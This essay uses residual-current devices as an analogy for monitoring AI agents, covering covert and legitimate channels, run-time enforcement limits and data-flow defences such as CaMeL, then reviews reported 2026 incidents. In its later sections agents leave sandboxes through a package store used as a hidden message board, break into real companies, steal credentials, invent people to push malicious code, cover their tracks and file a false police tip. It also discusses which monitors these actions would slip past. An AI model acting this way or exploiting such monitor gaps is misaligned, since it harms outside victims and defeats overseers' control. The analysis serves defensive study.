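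One reply is that agents should not have such jobs yet. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But the agencies also report in the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so the advice has not resolved the problem.

Narrower stops are more practical. MuleSoft's switch can halt one agent and leave the rest running, and Axios lists other levels, from a single request or session up to a company's entire account. This is equivalent to selectivity among RCDs. A narrow stop works if the operator can tell which agent is at fault, but it may not stop the whole problem when agents have been sharing information or credentials.

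An agent can also be made safe without being shut down completely. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents keep some functions when others fail, that a backup be able to take over, and that operators be able to restore an earlier version that behaved well. The ambulance agent could lose its internet access and its power to change records, but continue to suggest assignments for a human dispatcher to confirm. If the monitor flags the suggestions themselves, a simple program that sends the nearest free ambulance could replace the agent. That would be slower or less efficient, but the service needs a fallback like this anyway, because a power cut or software fault could also make the agent fail.

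A fallback takes time to start, and the operator can't safely withdraw the agent's permission before the fallback is ready. If dispatchers need two minutes to take over but the agent's permission expires after 30 seconds, nobody assigns ambulances for 90 seconds. The operator could keep dispatchers on standby, or let the permission to assign ambulances last longer than the permission to use the internet. The second option is cheaper, but a faulty agent could keep misdirecting ambulances for two minutes after the monitor had withdrawn its other permissions.

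## Harm that neither the device nor the monitor detects

A person standing on a dry wooden floor who touches the live and neutral wires at the same time can die without tripping a working RCD. All the current that goes out comes back, so there is no difference for the device to detect. Similarly, when an AI agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use, a monitor's two records agree, and the monitor detects nothing.

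### Touching live and neutral at once

Suppose a heater draws 10 A and a person with a body resistance of 1,000 ohms touches both wires. Another 230 mA flows out along the live wire, through the person and back along the neutral. The balance law gives:

iL + iN = 10.23 A − 10.23 A = 0

The person's current cancels just as the heater's does. Electrically, the person is equivalent to another appliance drawing about 53 watts.

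Even a ring that could detect a billionth of an ampere would detect nothing here, because the currents through it sum to zero however much current the person carries. When direct current disables a ring, by contrast, there is a residual current, and a Type B device can detect it. Measuring the live current separately would not help either, because a lamp could cause the same rise.

The device may still trip if the person is poorly insulated from the ground. If 40 mA flows through their feet to earth, the residual current is 40 mA, enough to trip a 30 mA device. The U.S. Department of Labor warns that a GFCI does not protect someone who holds a live wire and a neutral wire, or two live wires. It also says that the ground fault, which a GFCI detects, is the most common form of shock hazard.

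Several other faults leave the currents balanced, and ABB (2022) recommends dedicated devices for them.

| Fault | Why the currents can stay equal | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Too much current flows, but all of it returns | Fuse or overcurrent breaker |
| Short circuit from live to neutral | As for an overload | Fuse or overcurrent breaker |
| Arcing at a loose connection | The arc is part of the normal loop | Arc-fault device, which looks for the irregular current of an arc |
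| Overvoltage | The voltage rises without a leak to earth | Surge protector |
| Person touching live and neutral | The person carries current like an appliance | Insulation, covers, and switching off before working on the wires |

The protection in the last row keeps people away from the wires. Once someone is touching both wires, no ordinary device in the fuse box can be relied on to cut the power.

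### A wrong payment with an approved tool

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. The agent may use only one payment tool and contact only the bank's host. It confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends £4,800 to the wrong one.

The system-level record shows that the payment program started and contacted the bank. The permitted call to the payment tool accounts for both events, so the set of unexplained effects, U, is empty. The byte balance also holds, because the whole request went through the approved proxy. The size of the request is normal too, since a wrong eight-digit account number takes as many bytes as the right one.

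Unlike an RCD, this monitor can be improved by narrowing the permission. The company could allow a payment only if its account and amount match those on an invoice. The wrong payment would then fall outside the permission and appear in U. But a payment on a forged invoice would still pass, because neither record shows whether the company owed the money.

McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, describes the same gap in existing controls. A sandbox doesn't protect against misuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs for its job. Software that monitors a computer for malicious activity can detect what runs but not the intent behind it, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder looks normal. McKerchar's suggestions include fixed-form tools, in which the agent chooses a few values and a separate program writes the request. Such a tool would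 stop the agent from writing its own requests to the bank, but not from choosing the wrong supplier.

An agent that deliberately tried to avoid detection could do so most easily by staying within its permissions.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a similar problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading any other files. But the program needs the confidential data to do its work, so the customer also has to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner.

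Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong results, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The wrong payment is one such result, and the unpaid supplier will eventually complain. If the agent had instead emailed the company's customer list to an approved supplier, nothing would be missing and the company might never find out.

The paper sorts the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

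| Channel | Lampson's example | Possible counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A shared folder that outsiders can also read |
| Legitimate | The bill for using the program | The wording of an approved email |
| Covert | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The timing of permitted requests |

A monitor of unexplained effects is most useful against storage channels, because system-level records include file writes. Someone still has to identify every place where a program can store information, which Lampson considered the main difficulty. The monitor misses leaks through a legitimate channel, because the agent has permission to send the message and the two records agree no matter what the message reveals. A covert channel may not appear in either record, since system-level records do not normally include small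 changes in the computer's speed.

Total isolation would close every channel, but a program that may not call any other program, even the operating system, can do very little. Lampson therefore proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer calculates the bill from published rules, and the service can only accept or refuse it. Similarly, the company with the payment agent could have its accounting software fill in the supplier and the amount from an approved order, so that the agent decides only whether to pay.

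### Rules that a monitor can enforce during a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only what a program has done so far and the step it is about to take. The monitor stops the program when that step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way, and so does a gate that checks an agent's tool calls. An enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

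- The rule judges each run on its own, because the monitor cannot see other runs.
- If a partial run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some particular step.

The reason for the second condition is that the monitor cannot see the future. If a partial run is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to reject it immediately, since the program might stop there. Write ok(r) for "run r obeys the rule" and r·s for run r followed by further steps s. The second and third conditions are then:

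not ok(r) ⇒ not ok(r·s), for every s

not ok(r) ⇒ not ok(the first i steps of r), for some i

Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block any attempt to send.

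A monitor that works by blocking actions cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen, just as an RCD cannot keep a freezer running by cutting its power. If a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can still do nothing. A monitor could likewise block an agent from paying the same invoice twice, but could not ensure that the agent pays it at all.

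Adding a deadline to a rule makes a violation visible at a definite moment, but may not make the rule enforceable. If an invoice is due within 30 days, a monitor can report on day 31 that the agent missed the deadline, but it cannot keep the deadline from passing. Schneider shows that a limit counted in the program's own steps can be enforceable where a limit in seconds is not, because halting the program stops the step count but does not stop time.

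AgentSpy, the system-level monitor described earlier, reflects this division, because Bühler and colleagues treat prohibitions and obligations separately. One system call is enough to show that an agent broke a prohibition, so AgentSpy raises an alert. A failure to meet an obligation, such as following the developers' guidance, is certain only when the run ends, so it gives a score for a developer to interpret.

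The three conditions are necessary, but the monitor must also be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. The definition of a banned action can also be incomplete. For example, a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a ban on sending works only if it covers them all.

The monitor missed the wrong payment because it had no reliable list of what the company owed and to whom. Schneider's result does not explain the miss, because "never pay the wrong supplier" is a safety property, violated at a definite step, and a monitor with such a list could enforce it. Leaks are a harder case, because even a complete record of a run may not show whether one occurred.

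### Why a single run cannot show a leak

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why "no secret may influence the output" is not a rule about single runs. In its example, a program holds a secret bit and on each run outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, with nothing determining which. The rule requires that the possible outputs not depend on the secret, regardless of how likely each output is. The program obeys it because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A second program that always outputs the secret breaks the rule, even though each of its runs could also be a run of the first program.

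| Secret | Output | Can the first program do this? | Can the second program do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Every run of the leaking program is also a possible run of the acceptable one, so a monitor that allows every run of the acceptable program must also allow every run of the leaking one. More detailed output logs would not help, because the programs differ only in what they could have done in other runs.

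An agent might read a confidential customer list and then write to a supplier, "Tuesday suits us for the delivery." Whether the message reveals anything about the list depends on whether a different list would have led the agent to choose another day. The record of the run could be identical either way.

Comparing two runs can sometimes show that a program breaks the rule. One strict version requires that runs with the same public inputs always have the same public outputs, so a program breaks it if two runs that differ only in the secret have different public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider describe how to turn such rules into ordinary safety properties of a combined system made of two copies of the program side by side.

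A company could test an agent this way before using it by giving it the same job twice with different invented customer lists. However, an agent's behaviour also varies when the list stays the same, as the repeated runs in the AgentSpy study showed. The testers would have to remove the randomness or compare many runs, and even then they would have checked only the lists they tried. A tripwire that worked during a job would need a second copy of the agent running alongside the first.

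The alternative is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check. Schneider notes that all run-time mechanisms that claim to prevent leaks work this way. The ban on sending after reading a file is such a rule, because a program that obeys it can't put the file's contents in a later message. But the ban also stops an agent from paying an invoice it has read, and a rule that forbade every action would prevent all useful work along with all leaks.

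### Limiting how much can leave

Limiting how much information a channel can carry can reduce the remaining risk. For example, restricting the form of the bill can cut its capacity to a few bits or tens of bits. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels if the customer can accept some leakage, because this uses fewer resources than masking.

If a tool accepts one of n fixed choices, each call can carry at most:

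C = log₂ n bits

A tool with eight choices carries three bits per call, leaving aside the timing of the calls, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 86 calls. A free-text email of 2,000 bytes has room for 16,000 bits, or 62 such keys. Where the job allows it, replacing free text with fixed choices greatly reduces how much an agent can reveal.

According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply to Lampson that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it down unreasonably. His conclusion about legitimate channels is too optimistic for today's agents. A program can still be useful if its bill has a fixed form, but many agents are used to write emails and reports, which would be less useful in a fixed form.

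A limit on bits also doesn't limit how much harm an agent can do. One bit can reveal whether a company intends to accept a takeover offer, and the wrong payment took only one call.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking follows each piece of information through a job and restricts what the agent can do with it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content. For example, an account number may look ordinary but be dangerous because a stranger supplied it.

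A prominent design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 to protect agents from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one language model sees the user's request but not the untrusted text, and writes a short program for the job. A second model extracts facts from the untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a set of rules.

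One rule for payments is that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. Suppose the company treats its own supplier register and approved orders as trusted, and incoming email as untrusted. The rule would then have these results:

| Payment | Result |
|---|---|
| To an account number in a forged emailed invoice | Blocked |
| To an account number in a genuine emailed invoice | Blocked |
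| To the wrong supplier in the company's own register | Allowed |

The rule stops the forgery, which comparing tool calls with events would miss. It also trips unnecessarily on the genuine invoice, and it does not catch the agent's original mistake, because the wrong account number came from a trusted source.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, with comparable task performance. Strict rules can reduce performance more. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their own extension of it both blocked 17 of the tasks. Another 22 failed under both systems because the model's program did not do what the user wanted.

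Before any tool runs, the extension, CaMeLoT, checks every path the program could take. Schneider's limits on monitors that watch a single run therefore do not apply to it, and it can enforce some rules that those monitors cannot, such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on". It simplifies loops to make this check possible, so it may reject some safe programs.

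Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT and a simplified version of CaMeL on seven unsafe plans for an agent that responds to security alerts. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and the simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the plans to go beyond CaMeL's rules, so the result shows what kinds of error each system can find, not how often those errors occur.

Tracking becomes harder when agents work together. Lampson wrote in 1973 that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that confining each agent separately is not enough. One agent may correctly treat some text as untrusted and then include it in a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction.

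Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass on the origin of data along with the data. In their tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0 per cent when the agents also shared the origin of data. The last improvement is small in these tests, but it closes a gap that an attacker could look for. The fix also made the agents less useful, though they found the loss was only modest with the strongest models.

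Labels alone can't determine whether a summary or a changed document reveals a secret. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system for personal assistants that combines tracking with a check on meaning. It labels private records by owner, and software outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When necessary, a language model compares the proposed output with the protected records. This model does not receive the agent's conversation, so an outsider cannot use the conversation to manipulate it.

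FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent against one kind of attempt to extract private information. Agents using it completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best earlier defence. The agent can't skip the check, but the check depends on a model correctly identifying what a text reveals.

Tracking works best alongside a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an agent misled by hidden instructions can send private data in a plausible message. Checks on the origin of data can stop some of those messages, and the sandbox limits programs that try to bypass the approved tools. In 2026, according to McKerchar, no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or a similar design, and many products left the sandbox off by default.

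## Cases of agents leaving their permitted channels, and how they were noticed

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests without the safeguards that come with released models. Some sent traffic along a route nobody had permitted, while others stayed on a permitted route, where their traffic would have matched what the operator allowed. The three organisations noticed these cases without using a balance check, so any claim about whether one would have tripped is an inference.

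### An open connection in an offline test

The simplest cases occurred in tests that Irregular, a cybersecurity company, had built for Anthropic. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected. While looking for its target, Claude reached real computers without having to break out of anything, and it gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

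In four runs, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package mentioned earlier. In the sixth run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic later restarted that model from several points in the run, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by chance.

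Anthropic found the three incidents by searching the records of its own tests, not through an alarm. It began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and by the following day had found the incidents among 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The package registry's security system had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review.

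A fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, when it realised that its first search had missed some of them.

A byte balance would almost certainly have tripped in all four incidents. No traffic to the internet was permitted, so any packet to an outside address would have been a remainder. Even if the research model had sent only one 60-byte packet to each of its 9,000 targets, the remainder would have been 540,000 bytes. There was no legitimate traffic whose measurement error could have hidden those bytes, as it could have hidden the small stolen file in the earlier illustration. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that took an hour to respond could still have stopped most of the activity.

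That conclusion depends on where the monitor gets its list of permitted hosts. The network settings were wrong, so a monitor that copied its list from them would have treated the whole internet as permitted. An electrician who runs the earth wire through an RCD's ring makes a similar error. The list has to come from a separate statement of what the test allows, such as the prompt that told Claude it was offline. It would also matter whether Anthropic or Irregular wrote the list, because they had misunderstood each other.

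Unlike a packet count, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by false claims in that reasoning. Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it accepted the models' stated belief that the internet was simulated and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

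Irregular's environment also connected an OpenAI model to the internet by mistake. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which the fictional target again had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular about its own cases. The timing suggests that Anthropic's review led to this discovery, though OpenAI does not say so. OpenAI gives no date for the break-in, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed. A byte balance should have tripped here too, because the permitted internet traffic was again zero.

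### A package store that could reach the internet

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet. In many of the training runs and tests involved, agents also had no permission to contact one another. But they could install software from a package store, a service on OpenAI's own network. The store had internet access so that it could fetch new packages.

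According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on May 8 had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach them through the package store, but the attempt left a file there. On May 12 another agent needed a different missing file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Agents began finding such notes the next day and gradually came to use the store as a message board. They could write the notes without exploiting a security flaw because the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them save files.

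The agents' later actions were more serious, and OpenAI noticed some of them.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note for other agents | Nothing |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the store | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| June 26 | Gained administrator control of the store | An alert the next day about scanning inside the research network |
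| July 4 | Overloaded the store until it failed | An alert on July 5 |
| July 8 | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Nothing |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | Gained administrator control of a research cluster | An alert about unusual use of credentials |

The alert that led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests came on July 19, 68 days after the first note and eight days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion three days earlier, and OpenAI connected the two events on July 20. METR counted 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages on the message board, according to an article in Infosecurity Magazine, and over 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

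### Two alerts before the break-in

OpenAI could have stopped the agents on June 27, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face. Responders traced an alert that day to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert worked like a residual-current monitor, which raises an alarm but leaves the power on.

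That advice had some justification, because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test and a switch that tripped on every scan would stop many legitimate runs. But the responders had also found agents communicating without permission, which was not part of the test.

OpenAI responded much more firmly to the July 5 alert. It took the store offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials, and over two days it blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the agents were noticed because they had overloaded the store, which is more like a fuse blowing than an RCD tripping.

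The leaders of the July response also did not know the message board existed or understand how significant it was, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. A switch that acts on its own signal does not depend on teams sharing this kind of information.

### Where a balance check would have to sit

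A byte balance around OpenAI's sandboxes would not have detected the agents' route through the package store, because every byte sent that way went to a permitted host. The store then forwarded requests to the internet from outside the sandbox. To detect this, OpenAI would have needed a second check around the store.

Comparing destinations would work better there than comparing byte counts, which may not match because a store can supply many agents from one downloaded copy of a package. If the store were permitted to contact only known package libraries, a request to any other outside host would be an unexplained effect. This check would probably have tripped on May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in. It would have missed a request sent through one of the permitted libraries.

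An event comparison could have tripped even earlier, before any traffic reached the internet. Installing a package requires downloading a file, not saving one, so a permission limited to downloads would not have covered the file left on May 8 or the note of May 12. A permission to "use the package store" would have covered both. OpenAI's access settings matched this broader permission, since the agents' credentials let them save files. Some jobs may have needed to save files, in which case the narrower permission would have caused unwanted trips.

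One attempt would have been visible even at the sandbox boundary. On July 9 an agent tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent then got out through the store. A monitor that counted refused connections as unexplained effects would have tripped two days before the break-in. However, agents often try connections that fail, so stopping a run after one refusal could cause many unwanted trips.

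OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring, which works differently, by reading the models' reasoning, would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in. In July, earlier versions already covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents. They did not cover these cybersecurity tests, which were like a circuit without an RCD in a house where other circuits have one.

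The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was arguably unauthorised. A monitor would have had less to find if the agents had written less, or had persuaded themselves that Hugging Face was part of a simulation, as Mythos 5 did with its targets. A check on the store's destinations would not have depended on what the agents wrote, but someone would have had to realise beforehand that the store was a possible way out.

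### A test with permitted internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to find hidden data on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, as it usually did in cybersecurity tests at the time, so they could download tools and work under conditions close to those of a human attacker. Their instructions named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't explain what the agents could do with their internet access.

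In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with its own model, Mythos 5, included such actions. The tenth run was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 44 runs, with five other models, included none.

The runs were not independent, so they do not give a reliable rate for either model. One agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public view.

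In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found that no harm resulted. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended more on human vigilance than on technical barriers.

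The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The first actions went unnoticed for up to three days, but AISI responded to its alert far more quickly than OpenAI did to its alert of June 27.

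A byte balance would have stayed at zero because the agents were allowed to contact any outside host. AISI's alert was closer to a tripwire for unusual behaviour, and it depended on one agent choosing to disguise its traffic. The same proposal sent over an ordinary connection would have looked much like a programmer's normal work.

An event comparison might have tripped, depending on how AISI worded the permission. Permission to "use the internet" would have covered creating an account and proposing a code change, while permission to "download tools" would have covered neither. The narrower permission matches AISI's purpose, but someone would have had to write it before the test, in a form that software could check. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

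OpenAI had a milder case of the same kind in May. In a training run with permitted web access, agents found access tokens that strangers had exposed online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July break-in. Comparing traffic could not distinguish the agents' unauthorized use of someone else's token from authorized use of the same permitted connection.

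### A false tip on a police website

On July 18 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the killing and had a tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model could not log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

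Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. The police system flagged it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. The company disclosed it on October 9, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter kept the tip from misleading an investigation, but it also removed the best chance that a person would read it and ask where it came from.

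Neither kind of balance check would have tripped, because the model used its approved browser on a website it had been sent to, and its instructions allowed it to submit forms. A true tip of the same length would have produced the same traffic and events. Of these cases, this one is most like a person touching live and neutral together, which a residual-current device does not detect because the current stays balanced.

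Software could have enforced a ban on submitting any form, and the ban would have prevented the tip. But it would also have ruled out many of the tasks people do on websites. The actual instruction, to submit nothing destructive, allowed those tasks but required Haiku 4.5 to judge each form, and no separate monitor stopped the model when it judged wrongly.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, one of which includes the tip. In the others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less serious than the break-ins during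 its cybersecurity tests.

In the first two of those other groups, a byte balance would probably have stayed at zero, assuming the agents had permission to visit the sites, because the harm came from what they asked the servers to do. The fetch tool is harder to classify. The agents stayed inside an approved tool, so all their traffic went through the permitted route. A record of the hosts the tool reached might have shown a violation if the limit was on which hosts it could contact, but would have looked normal if the limit was on something else, such as the form of a request.

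### Signals and delays

Live security alerts uncovered AISI's case and, eventually, OpenAI's. People found the other cases with a known signal by going back through old records, often prompted by news from elsewhere. Without OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find incidents that were already three months old.

These accounts cover only cases that were discovered, so the delays in noticing them may be shorter than is typical. AISI said it was still auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour.

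The table separates unpermitted traffic, which a check at the right boundary could catch, from activity on a permitted route, which comparing traffic could not detect. The entries in the last column are inferences.

| Route | Case | What revealed it | Delay | Would a balance check have tripped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermitted | Three incidents in Anthropic's offline tests | Search of transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Yes, at the first packet to an outside host |
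| Unpermitted | January incident in Anthropic's offline tests | Gathering of transcripts for METR | Six to eight months | Yes, at the first packet to an outside host |
| Unpermitted | OpenAI model in Irregular's offline test | Notice from Irregular | Unknown | Yes, at the first packet to an outside host |
| Unpermitted | OpenAI agents on the internet through the package store | One team's observation, then three alerts | Days to the observation, 54 days to the last alert | Yes around the store, no around the sandbox |
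| Permitted | Notes between OpenAI agents in the package store | One team's observation, then three alerts | About two weeks to the observation, 68 days to the last alert | Only an event comparison with a downloads-only permission |
| Permitted | AISI's test with open internet access | Alert about unusual data transfers | Up to three days | Only an event comparison with a narrow permission |
| Permitted | False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic's test logs | 72 days | No |
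| Permitted | Claude getting round its fetch tool's limits | Anthropic's account does not date the signal | Unknown | Only if the limit concerned hosts and the monitor recorded those reached |
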